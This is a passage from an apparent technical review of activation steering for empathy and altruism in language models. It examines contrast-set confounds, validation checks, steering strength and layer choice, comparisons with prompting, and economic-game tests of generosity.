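**Differences other than care.** *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists ways the two groups in a contrast set often differ by accident, including length, sentence structure, shared words, answer format and task framing.

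In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether one sentence contradicted another or followed from it. On the contradiction items, the models nearly always answered "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. A vector built from these successes and failures therefore captured a preference for one label over the other rather than better reasoning. A care vector would have the same fault if the caring option in a multiple-choice test were always "Yes".

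The study names three remedies: balancing the labels across the two groups, projecting out the directions that produce the labels, or adding copies of the examples with the labels swapped. Balancing seems the safest for care. Projection requires the researcher to know the unwanted direction, and it also removes any part of care that lies along it. The neutral-text method of Sofroniew and colleagues doesn't require that knowledge, but it can only remove what varies in neutral text. They deliberately left pleasantries out of their neutral dialogues, so the method probably leaves politeness in the vector.

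Braun asked why steering works for some behaviours and not for others. He tested whether a steering vector made Llama-2-7B-Chat more likely to give the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer. On average it did, but for about a third of the test questions it made the matching answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. The first is how closely each pair's difference aligns with the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. In the toy model, pairing the replies in the order given yields the differences (2, −1) and (4, −1), whose cosines with the vector (3, −1) are 0.99 and nearly 1. Pairing them the other way round yields (2, −3) and (4, 1), which give the same vector but lower cosines of 0.79 and 0.84. For the behaviours that steered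 worst, many differences were nearly perpendicular to the vector. They also partly cancelled out, so a typical difference was more than four times as long as the vector, compared with about twice as long for the best behaviours.

The second property is how well the two groups separate along the vector. Braun measured this with the distance between the two average readings, divided by the typical spread within a group:

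d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average readings of the two groups, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. In the toy example, the readings 8 and 12 have an average of 10 and a variance of 4, and the readings 1 and −1 have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so d′ is 10/√2.5, or about 6.3. When the groups overlap, one fixed push moves some activations too far and others not far enough.

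Braun tested whether better prompts would help, using seven ways of prompting, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but none steered clearly better than the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were generally hard to steer with all. Braun concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours. The test covered one older model and only multiple-choice answers, so it may not apply to free conversation. Still, care looks like a risky candidate for a single vector. Comforting a grieving user, calling an ambulance and leaving an angry person alone can all be caring, and there is no obvious reason why their activation differences should point the same way. Once the activations exist, checking the agreement between pairs takes very little compute, and a low value suggests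 splitting care into narrower traits.

Filtering only helps if the judge can tell a caring reply from an uncaring one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge against two human raters, who agreed with it in 91% of comparisons. But these were easy cases, because each comparison paired a reply the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. A robot that stops for the old man but says something curt would be harder to judge.

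An independent project from 2026 shows how unreliable a model can be as a judge. Its author used a language model to help write 135 pairs of replies covering 15 human values, such as empathy, fairness and privacy, and used the pairs to find a "pro-human" direction in OLMo-3-32B, a base model. The author then asked OLMo whether the text it had written with or without steering was kinder, and repeated each question with the order of the texts reversed. In 58 to 72% of cases the model gave no answer or contradicted itself, and its remaining answers showed no coherent pattern.

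Steering with the direction nevertheless seemed to make the model's text more considerate, although people had not finished rating the text blind. So a model can have a usable direction related to kindness even if it can't answer questions about kindness. A researcher working with a base model needs people or a more capable model as the judge.

The same author turned the direction into a public game. Players submitted short texts, each scored by how far it moved the model's activations along the direction when placed before 16 neutral prompts. Among about 170 entries, strings of brackets and emoticons scored higher than "be kind and honest". The author then scored the best entries on two Llama models, using directions built from the same 135 pairs. Of the 30 most anti-human texts, 80% had the same sign on both Llama models, compared with 33% of the 30 most pro-human texts. The winning pro-human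 entry, a sentence about the infinite value of human beings, scored negative on the larger Llama, so its high score on OLMo probably doesn't reflect a concept of human value that all three models share.

### Checking the direction before using it

The most common check uses held-out pairs, examples set aside before computing the vector. If the vector can't sort these, it has probably fitted accidents of the training examples. Sorting them correctly is much weaker evidence that the vector will steer the model well. The pro-human direction sorted its held-out pairs perfectly at all five layers tested, but adding it worked cleanly at only one of them and did almost nothing at the two deepest. Held-out pairs also share the faults of the training pairs, so if caring replies are longer in one set, they will be longer in the other.

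A stricter test uses texts from a different source than the training data. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it. On held-out examples, it chose correctly among 15 emotions between 39 and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training data. Their main emotion vectors passed the same test.

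Random vectors provide a baseline for how well an arbitrary direction separates two groups of texts. Cadile compared an empathy probe in Phi-3-mini, a small open model, with 100 random vectors on 30 held-out texts, 15 empathetic and 15 unempathetic. Each score was the chance that an empathetic text gets a higher reading than an unempathetic one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The empathy probe scored 1 and the random vectors averaged 0.5, but one random vector in twenty scored above about 0.86. Scores that high would be much rarer if the two groups were alike, so the groups probably differ in many ways besides empathy. Beating random vectors therefore can't show which difference the probe picked up.

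Random vectors are more informative when the researcher adds them to the activations, because adding any large vector changes the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their persona vectors, and also vectors computed from the real examples with randomly swapped labels. The real persona vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of either control. But the controls lowered the sycophancy score in 8 of 10 comparisons, so a care vector that reduces flattery a little may have no more effect than a random one.

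Removing keywords tests whether a probe reacts only to words such as "compassion". Cadile removed 41 such keywords from the held-out texts, with about 13 replacements per pair, and the probe for Phi-3-mini still separated the groups perfectly. The probe therefore doesn't rely on these words alone, but it could still be reacting to the texts' tone, structure or length, which stayed the same.

Keeping the wording fixed and changing only the facts is more convincing. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, feels great and wants more, and they varied only the dose. In the later layers, the reading for "terrified" was clearly higher at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although the user sounded equally happy in both messages. In the robot example, the man on the kerb could say either that he can't remember where he lives or that he can't remember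 who won the match. A direction for care should respond much more to the first.

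## Steering how caring the model sounds

Once a direction has passed these checks, a researcher can add it to the model's activations while the model writes. The researcher must choose which layer to change, how strongly to steer, which tokens to change, and whether to steer every reply or only some. Most studies of steered empathy score the wording of the replies, so they measure how much empathy the model expresses, not what it would do to help someone.

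### Strength, layer and tokens

In the toy model, the care vector v was (3, −1), and one uncaring reply had the activation h = (1, 2). With a steering strength of 0.5, the researcher adds (1.5, −0.5), and the activation becomes (2.5, 1.5). The product h · v rises from 1 to 6, past the cut-off of 5 that separated caring from uncaring replies. Dividing this product by the length of v, about 3.16, gives the activation's component along v, which rises from 0.32 to 1.90. The researcher can tell whether the steering worked only from the resulting text, because adding any vector to an activation raises the component along that vector.

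Strengths from different studies are hard to compare because they multiply vectors of different lengths. If the researcher first scales v to length 1, the same push takes a strength of 1.58 instead of 0.5. The strength needed also depends on how many layers are steered. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* added emotion vectors at every layer of a Llama-3 model, and strengths between 0.05 and 0.35 were enough.

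In that study, 190 participants rated the emotion in each text from 0 to 7. When the researchers steered towards fear, its average rating rose from 0.85 with no steering to 4.80 at a strength of 0.35. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell to 3.83, while the rating for surprise hardly changed. The texts became harder to understand as the strength rose, and about 0.15 was a reasonable compromise between emotion and clarity. Empathy was not among the six emotions tested.

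People may also prefer moderate warmth to strong warmth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained a vector that made Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning friendly, humorous and inclined to talk about its own supposed feelings. In a test with 297 people, this behaviour increased steadily as the steering strength rose from −1 to 1, and the text stayed coherent. But in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, the model was most engaging at 0.5 and less so at 1. Participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points higher than the cold ones for engagement on a 100-point scale, but no higher for helpfulness. Relationship-seeking differs from caring, because a model could befriend a lonely user without attending to what that user needs.

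Most researchers steer at a layer near the middle of the model. Cadile found that the best layer for an empathy direction varied from 8 to 16 across three models. A plausible reason is that early layers don't yet represent what the text is about, while steering in the last layers leaves little further processing through which it can affect the words.

Steering usually adds the vector at every token of the reply, which can interfere with everything else the model is doing. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. This still changes the reply, because attention copies information from those tokens into later ones. They tested the method on topics and concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and checked how well the steered models still solved school arithmetic problems. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of them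 without steering, 68% with those four tokens steered and 9% with every token steered. Bao and colleagues found their vectors by training. They warn that a difference-of-means vector, made by subtracting averages, can't simply be moved to the prompt in this way, so the result may not apply to a vector for care made that way.

The last choice is whether to steer every reply. Leaving the vector on is simplest, but a delivery robot would then speak as tenderly to a customer asking about opening hours as to the old man on the kerb. A researcher could instead run a probe for distress on each incoming message and add the care vector only when the reading passes a cut-off. The steering would then fail whenever the probe missed someone's need, which is probably most likely when people hide their distress.

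### Three ways to sound empathetic

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* contains the most detailed test of steering expressed empathy. It uses EPITOME, which gives a reply 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things a supportive reply can do. An emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern, such as telling the old man "I'm sorry, that must be frightening". An interpretation shows an understanding of his situation, such as saying that he has probably walked further than he meant to. An exploration asks about his situation, such as whether he remembers the name of his street.

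The researchers computed one direction for each of the three kinds of empathy in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each direction came from 100 forum replies in which human labellers had found that kind of empathy and 100 in which they had not. They left out very short posts and posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Leaving out posts about suicide and self-harm avoids stock safety messages, but it also excludes the people a poor reply could harm most.

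Each model then replied to 200 posts while the researchers added one direction at every token of the reply. They tried strengths of −1, 1 and 2 at every fourth layer from 3 to 31. At a strength of 1, steering at either layer 15 or layer 19 raised the intended score in all nine combinations of model and kind of empathy, and the researchers chose layer 15. Steering at the last layer gave erratic results; pushing Mistral towards emotional reactions there lowered its score for them from 1.03 to 0.01.

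A classifier trained on the human labels scored the replies, and so did the language model GPT-5-mini, following the same labelling instructions. The table gives the gains at layer 15 and a strength of 1, with the classifier's figure first.

| Kind of empathy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.080 / +0.135 | +0.100 / +0.135 | +0.120 / +0.225 |
| Explorations | +0.570 / +0.270 | +0.120 / +0.105 | +0.050 / +0.075 |
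| Interpretations | +0.320 / +0.030 | +0.160 / −0.060 | +0.350 / +0.085 |

On a scale from 0 to 2, most of these gains are small. The gain in emotional reactions on Llama is also unreliable, since it was only 0.03 in a separate run with other examples, with a margin of error that included zero. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 raised the classifier's scores for explorations and interpretations much further, with interpretations on Mistral gaining 1.36, but it didn't raise emotional reactions on Llama any further. It also made the model somewhat less fluent. On Llama, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.0 to at most 8.4 at a strength of 1, and to as much as 10.1 at a strength of 2.

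The two raters' scores differ most for interpretations. The classifier gave unsteered Llama 0.46, while GPT-5-mini gave it 1.875, so close to the maximum that steering could barely raise it. In one published example, the classifier's score seems generous. A user describes lying on the grass on the way home and recommends enjoying nature. Steered Mistral agrees and adds general remarks about how calming nature is. The classifier's score rose from 0 to 2, although the reply shows little understanding of that particular person.

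No person rated the steered replies, and the researchers say human ratings are necessary before anyone treats these gains as better support. Automatic scores can be too high or too low. In the emotion study described above, human ratings of anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10 out of 7 as the steering strength increased, but the classifier barely detected the increase.

### Raising one kind lowers another

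Steering Llama towards explorations raised its exploration score by 0.57 but lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.225. The model asked more questions and expressed less sympathy. Qwen and Mistral showed the same trade-off, but their scores for emotional reactions fell by only 0.015 and 0.04.

The angles between the directions explain part of the pattern. In all three models, the directions for explorations and interpretations point partly away from each other (cosines between −0.45 and −0.53), as do those for emotional reactions and interpretations (−0.25 to −0.32). Steering towards explorations should therefore lower interpretations, and it did. But the directions for emotional reactions and explorations are almost at right angles (0.08 to 0.13), so steering towards explorations should have raised emotional reactions slightly, and it lowered them. The researchers suggest that questions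 may take up space in the reply that sympathy would otherwise have filled.

Much of the opposition between the directions seems to come from the choice of examples. If forum members who ask questions seldom interpret in the same message, examples rich in explorations will also be poor in interpretations. The researchers checked this on Llama by rebuilding the directions from groups with the same mix of the other two labels. The cosine between the exploration and interpretation directions moved from −0.41 to −0.14. Steering towards explorations then lowered emotional reactions by 0.05 instead of 0.12, and still raised explorations by 0.61. To increase one kind of empathy without losing another, it is probably worth balancing the data this way before trying more elaborate methods.

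The overlap between the directions still contributes to their effect. When the researchers removed from each direction whatever it shared with the other two and restored its original length, the direction for interpretations lost half its effect on Llama, while the one for explorations kept 84%. The three kinds of empathy are therefore distinct enough to steer separately, but they are not independent.

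The researchers also compared these directions with persona prompts. Telling a model "You are a cynical person" lowered its emotional reactions by 0.39 to 0.74, far more than steering at a strength of 1 raised them. The researchers measured how each of ten such prompts shifted the activations at layer 15, and how much of the shift lay within the space spanned by the three empathy directions. On average, that space captured only 2.6 to 3.1% of the shift's squared length, depending on the model, which means the part inside it was about 17% as long as the whole shift. Three random directions would be expected to capture less than 0.1% of the squared length, so the empathy directions have some connection to what the prompts do.

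The 3% is hard to interpret because a persona prompt also changes vocabulary, opinions and manner, so much of the other 97% may have nothing to do with empathy. Researchers could test this by removing the three directions from the activations while the persona prompt is in place and checking whether the empathy score still changes. Whatever the result, steering does not necessarily undo a prompt's effects. In one model, the persona "black person" scored 0.11 lower for emotional reactions than plain "person". Steering both towards emotional reactions raised both scores but widened the gap to 0.18.

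### Searching for the layer and tokens first

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) used a method they named STAR to try to find where in the model a trait arises before steering it. They had a language model write 64 short, unfinished exchanges about distressing news or bargaining, each with a fitting and an unfitting one-word ending. For example, after "The floods destroyed entire villages", the reply "That's" should continue with "devastating".

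They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each activation contributes to the model's preference for the fitting word. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a mismatched one. For each layer and token, it multiplies the difference between the two runs' activations by the gradient, which measures how strongly the preference responds to a small change in that activation. A large positive result suggests the activation supports the fitting word.

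In Llama-3.1-8B, this pointed to the last 15 tokens at layer 2 for emotional support, and at layer 3 for emotional disclosure, where the reply expresses feelings in the first person. Both layers are much earlier than layer 15, which worked best for EPITOME scores in a model of the same size and family.

The difference may come from what each study measured. A model mostly has to recognise bad news to complete "That's" with "devastating", and early layers can do much of that from individual words. Layer 2 may be where Llama detects the flood rather than where it forms a sympathetic reply. The finding about the last 15 tokens may partly result from how the prompts were built. They were 50 tokens long, and the first 35 held an instruction. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so if both runs began with the same instruction, their activations there were identical and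 the method had to assign them zero.

To build the vector, the team used at least 11 supportive texts and 11 detached ones, most of them generated by GPT-4 from a single handwritten pair. They chose the strength on 100 text-message conversations that they had set aside:

| Steering strength | Probability of positive sentiment | Perplexity of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.50 | 18 |
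| 2.0 | 0.92 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 90 |

They chose 2.0 because the next value up added little positive sentiment and made the text much less fluent. But positive sentiment is a poor measure of empathy, since "Great, have fun!" would score well even as a reply to a message about a funeral.

Three people then rated 200 replies for content, fit with the conversation, emotional tone and naturalness, without knowing how each was produced. On a scale from 1 to 5, the single replies averaged 3.53 with STAR, 2.76 with the same vector added at every layer and token, 2.54 without steering and 2.20 with a prompt asking for emotional support. The higher ratings for steered replies are encouraging, but each group contained only 10 to 46 replies. After correction for multiple comparisons, STAR's overall lead was statistically significant over the prompt and over steering at every layer and token. Its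 lead of about one point over no steering, the most important comparison for judging whether steering helps, was not significant.

The comparison with steering at every layer is also weaker evidence about where to steer than it seems. A vector computed at layer 2 may not mean the same thing at layer 20, and adding it at all 32 layers is a much stronger intervention. A fairer test would be to compute a vector at layer 15 and add it at that layer, using the strength that works best for it.

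Chebrolu and colleagues also ran automatic measures on 11,002 conversations, where STAR raised an index of empathy-related words by only about 0.01. In longer exchanges, the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 to about 0.78 with or without steering, so steering can't explain that rise.

A fixed vector pushes the model towards warmth whether or not the situation calls for it. In the worst examples from Chebrolu and colleagues, the steered model was asked who was coming sledding and replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." In a conversation about plans for the beach, it invented an unrelated story about men who had been drinking all day. The researchers suggest varying the vector's strength with the context.

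### Predicting whether steering will work

Varying the steering strength requires a way to predict how the model will respond to a given input. To study this, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models. They used 50 ordinary requests and 150 targets, including emojis, a formal tone and explicitly empathetic language. A language model classified each reply as missing the target, showing the target while still answering the request, or no longer making sense as an answer.

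Only 11 to 23% of the replies succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include every steering strength tried, many of them obviously too low or too high, so choosing the strength carefully would give a higher rate. Success rose and then fell as the strength increased, but the range that worked differed greatly between targets. For some targets, a small increase took the model from no visible effect to nonsense. The request also affected success, but less than the target did.

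The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of a reply. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the model again without steering, and compared the activations at several layers. The text is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the steering.

At the steered layer, the difference between the two runs is exactly the added vector. Later layers transform it and may turn it away from the original direction. If the two runs in the toy model differ by (2, 1) a few layers later, the cosine between (2, 1) and v = (3, −1) is 5/7.07, or about 0.71, so the change is still largely in the intended direction. If they differ by (1, 3) instead, the cosine is 0, and the change is unrelated to care as the vector represents it.

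Fan and colleagues fed such measurements to a set of decision trees. For difference-of-means vectors, the trees' macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to all three outcomes, was about 0.8 out of 1. It was about 0.7 for targets that were not in the training data. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the useful information, and the direction of the change mattered more than its size. The trees were most reliable at detecting excessive steering, catching around nine in ten cases. They were less reliable at identifying successful steering, which they often classified as too weak.

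This reduces the computation needed to find a suitable strength. A researcher can have the model generate a few tokens at each strength, rank the strengths by predicted success, and complete only the most promising replies. Completing up to 20 of these replies found a working strength 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as much text.

The method is limited as a way to make models caring because it predicts whether a judge will find empathetic language in a coherent reply, not whether sympathy was appropriate. A judge might well find empathetic language in "You have grown up into such an amazing person", even where that reply was inappropriate. The models were also small, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and the requests were general instructions rather than messages from people in distress.

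### Steering compared with asking

The simplest alternative to steering is to write "Respond empathetically to the seeker" in the prompt. The EPITOME study tried this and a second instruction, which asked for warm and compassionate acknowledgement of the person's feelings. The table compares how much steering and prompting raised the classifier's scores for emotional reactions.

| Model | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 | "Respond empathetically" | Request for warmth |
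|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.32 | +0.13 |

Asking worked much better than steering on Llama and about as well as the stronger steering on Qwen. On Mistral, the general request worked much better than steering. A third instruction, to show understanding and ask one follow-up question, raised explorations by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Steering at layer 15 raised them by at most 0.93, although the stronger steering at layer 19 raised them by 1.56 on Llama. The third instruction also shortened the replies, and on Qwen it lowered emotional reactions by 0.47, so prompts have side effects too. At layer 15, steering did clearly better than prompting only on interpretations, where GPT-5-mini's scores showed little of the gain that the classifier measured.

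The researchers offer these figures as a rough guide to scale, not a direct comparison, because they tried only a few hand-written prompts and used different formats for the two sets of runs. The steering runs used plain text, while the prompting runs used the chat format on which the models had been trained. The format alone seems to matter a good deal. With no request for empathy and no steering, Mistral scored 1.03 for emotional reactions on plain text and 1.47 in the chat format. That difference is larger than any gain in emotional reactions from steering in any of the three models.

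Chebrolu and colleagues found the opposite: their prompt scored worst. There are two reasons to doubt that this would hold for a typical assistant. They call their model Llama-3.1-8B, without the "Instruct" that marks the version trained to follow instructions, and a model without that training may largely ignore a request. Also, many of the conversations were friends making plans by text message, where one reply that got top marks was "Sure thing! See ya then," but their long prompt asked for validation and thoughtful open-ended questions.

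In broader tests, prompting works better than the simplest kind of steering. One benchmark covers hundreds of concepts and scores replies from 0 to 2. Bao and colleagues list scores on it of 1.08 for prompting Gemma-2-9B and 0.32 for steering it with difference-of-means vectors, the kind used in nearly all the empathy studies. Their own trained vectors scored 0.91 on that model and narrowly beat prompting on a smaller model and a larger one.

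Steering has two advantages that these scores don't measure. Its strength can be adjusted more finely than the wording of a prompt, and users find it harder to override. Kirk and colleagues chose steering over prompting for both reasons, since they needed five fixed levels of warmth that participants couldn't talk the model out of. Bao and colleagues likewise found that prompted behaviour gave way most easily when a user's message asked for the opposite. But steering's resistance to users' requests can be a fault in a model that is supposed to care. Someone who writes "please stop being sympathetic and just tell me what the scan means" has said what they need, and a prompted model can comply more easily than one with a vector added to every token.

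## Steering what the model does for others

Kinder wording does little for a person in need unless the model also acts to help. To test whether steering makes a model act more caringly, a researcher gives it something to lose and checks whether it gives up more of it to help someone when the steering vector is added. Four studies have come close to this test, one using scripted emergencies and three using economic games.

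### Helping at the expense of a task

Cadile took the emergencies from Empathy-in-Action, a benchmark that two developers published in 2024. Its five text games are Food Delivery, The Listener, The Maze, The Protector and The Duel. In each, the player's goal conflicts with helping a person in trouble. In The Protector, a player who is collecting coins sees someone harassing another person. The Listener involves a risk of suicide.

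Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about these scenes. In each pair, one text put the person first and the other put the task first. Cadile used 35 of the pairs to compute a direction in each of three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini and Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed.

Cadile tested detection on the other 15 pairs and measured it by AUROC, the chance that a caring text gets a higher reading than an uncaring one. At the best layer, it was 1.00 in Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. Fifteen texts of each kind allow 225 comparisons, so 0.996 means that one comparison was wrong. Cadile chose the best of five layers using these same texts, which inflates the scores somewhat. At layer 8, Qwen scored only 0.79.

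Cadile then steered the models in three of the games, with five replies at each steering strength. The table gives the success rates and how far apart the caring and uncaring texts lay along the direction (at layer 16 in Qwen and layer 12 in the other models).

| Model | Success rate | Gap between caring and uncaring texts | Strongest push, as a multiple of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 12.3 | 1.6 |
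| Phi-3-mini | 61.7% | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Dolphin | 94.4% (towards empathy only) | 1.0 | 10 |

The paper doesn't define its success rate precisely. Cadile tried eight non-zero strengths on Qwen, and each result for one game and one layer is a multiple of one eighth. The rate therefore seems to be the share of strengths at which the replies changed in the intended direction. If so, a useless vector would succeed about half the time by chance, and 62 or 65% isn't far above that.

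In The Listener, the rate for Qwen and Phi-3 was exactly 50% at every layer. Cadile takes this as a sign that models resist steering when someone's life is at risk. But all three models already showed a lot of empathy in that game, so steering may have had little room to increase it.

When Cadile steered Dolphin away from empathy, the model produced empty replies, scraps of code and the word "move" over and over. Cadile suggests that safety training may keep a model stable under steering. A simpler explanation for the difference between models is that the same nominal strength is a far larger push in Dolphin, as the last column of the table shows. But this doesn't explain why Dolphin stayed more coherent under equally strong pushes towards empathy.

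The main limitation is that this study tested only written descriptions of actions. In The Protector, Qwen wrote that it would intervene to support the victim when steered towards empathy, and that finishing the task remained its priority when steered the other way. No game was running, so Qwen lost no coins by saying it would intervene. Cadile lists runs in the real games as future work.

### Care or lack of interest in the task

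It is also unclear what the direction represents. Cadile compared the probe's readings with human scores for 12 replies written by Phi-3, and they correlated fairly well (0.71). But all the readings were negative, and those for the caring replies were only closer to zero. Cadile concludes that the probe may detect an absence of task focus rather than the presence of empathy.

The negative readings are weak evidence for this, because a reading's sign depends on where the model's activations are centred. In the toy model, the caring replies had readings of 8 and 12 along the direction (3, −1), and the uncaring ones had readings of 1 and −1. Shifting every activation by (−5, 0) would lower all four readings by 15 and make them negative, but the probe would sort the replies just as well.

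The contrast set is a better reason for suspicion. Its uncaring texts come from an instruction to put efficiency first, so the caring texts differ from them both in attending to a person and in neglecting a goal. A robot steered along this direction might stop for the old man because the deadline has less influence on its choice, and it might also stop for a nice view. A researcher could check this by running the probe on a text in which the player abandons the coins to watch the sunset. A high reading would mean that the probe detects neglect of the task.

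When Cadile used the Qwen and Dolphin probes on the same 12 replies, their scores also barely correlated across models (−0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this to each model arranging its activations differently. That would explain why a vector can't be copied from one model into another, but here each model had its own probe, so the scores should still correlate if the probes measure the same thing. The probes may therefore measure different things, although 12 replies are too few to be sure.

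Even near-perfect detection wouldn't guarantee good steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating the two groups of activations and how well steering worked. Braun did find a relationship, but he divided the distance by the spread within each group, which may explain the different result.

### Giving away money

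Economic games measure generosity by how much a player gives, rather than by how they respond to an emergency. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but people give about 28% on average.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and self-interested instructions. The dilemmas covered matters such as donating money or helping a coworker. The researchers then added the vector at layer 20 while the model played six games. In the Dictator Game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3, so the vector had at least carried over from the dilemmas to a new kind of question.

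Steering away from altruism worked poorly. Gifts fell slightly as the strength was lowered to −2, then rose again in two of the games when it was lowered further. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than simply being the reverse of altruism. Gifts also had little room to fall from $15, and the model's text became less coherent as steering grew stronger, whether toward altruism or away from it.

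They also compared what the model wrote with what it chose. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, a judge's rating of the model's altruism tripled, but the payment rose by only half.

A second vector, for forgiveness, did worse. In a game where the other player had previously kept all the money, stronger steering made the model write more about rebuilding confidence but send less money. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated these replies as more forgiving, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would have thought the vector worked.

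Asking a model about its own altruism is no better a guide to how it will act. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models a questionnaire about their own altruism and 17 forced choices, such as keeping $10 or splitting it. On average, they rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum and made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. Models' self-ratings correlated only weakly with their choices (0.36, not statistically significant). This is more informative than the gap between the averages, which means little because a questionnaire score isn't a prediction of how often a model will share. The choices were hypothetical, and the prompts asked the model to advise a friend.

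### Features for giving

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted Llama-3.1-8B to whole-number answers and computed its average gift from the probabilities of the possible answers. The model gave 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of that difference, and kept 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts across nine wordings. They then ran the generous prompt again with some of these features set to their values from the selfish prompt.

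Changing 328 features that are mostly active in multi-step reasoning lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a random selection of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points. The researchers also grouped features by the words they make more likely. Features for strategy words such as "zero", "split" and "equal" had a substantial effect on the gift, while features for emotional words such as "sad" or "fun" had hardly any.

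This is evidence that steering can change a choice without working through tone. It also suggests that a vector for warm language may do little to increase giving. However, some of the strategy features promote the answers themselves, such as "0" and "50", so part of the effect may come more from producing a number than from weighing another player's interests.

Zhang and colleagues combined the reasoning and quick-judgment features into one steering vector and used it in other games. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much of $100 to send to a player who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% on average without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Unlike Sun and Zhang's vector, this one worked in both directions.

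But sending more in the Trust Game can also be a bet on getting more back. The Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it, is more revealing. The generous vector raised the smallest offer the model would accept as the responder. Someone who cared only about the other player would accept any offer, since refusing leaves that player with nothing. The vector seems closer to a preference for equal splits than to generosity, which fits the Dictator Game, where it moved gifts towards half.

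*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used the Ultimatum Game to study altruism in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model accepted or rejected offers of 10 to 100 game tokens from a pot of 100. The game is a poor measure of altruism because accepting even 10 tokens leaves both players better off than refusing, so a selfish player and an altruistic one should both accept. Across this game and three other tasks, on risk and creativity, steering often did better than a simple persona prompt. The advantage narrowed when the prompts included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

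### Playing generous

A language model can't spend any of the $100 it keeps, and the stranger doesn't exist, so the model loses nothing by giving away $55. It may give that much because it is continuing the text as a generous character would. In stories and reports of experiments, generous people give large, round sums.

Even without steering, a model's generosity can depend on details that shouldn't matter to the recipient. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the Dictator Game. Most models tended to split the money equally, whatever the amount or currency, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

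The next table sets the main steering results against this possibility.

| Result | How a model could produce it without care | A test that would tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes that it will help the victim (Cadile) | It continues the story with a kind hero | Run the game and count the coins it gives up |
| Gifts rise from $15 to $55 (Sun and Zhang) | It plays a generous character | Change how much the recipient needs the money |
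| Amounts sent rise from 16.4% to 43.2% (Zhang and colleagues) | It is drawn to equal splits or to numbers near 50 | Have it divide $100 between two accounts of its own |

Zhang and colleagues tested the last possibility by adding the vector while the model answered three arithmetic puzzles. Its answers hardly changed, but the correct answers were 1, 5 and 7, so the test was unlikely to reveal a bias towards 50. Dividing money between two accounts with the same owner would be a fairer control, because half is a natural answer there and nobody gains from it.

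Changing the recipient's need seems the most informative of these tests, and it is easy to run. The stranger in the Dictator Game has no described needs. A researcher could tell the model that the recipient can't afford insulin, that the recipient is a millionaire, or that the experimenter will burn whatever the model gives away. If the vector gave others' needs more weight, it should raise gifts most in the first case and not at all in the last. If it instead made the model play a generous character, the model might give $55 in all three cases.

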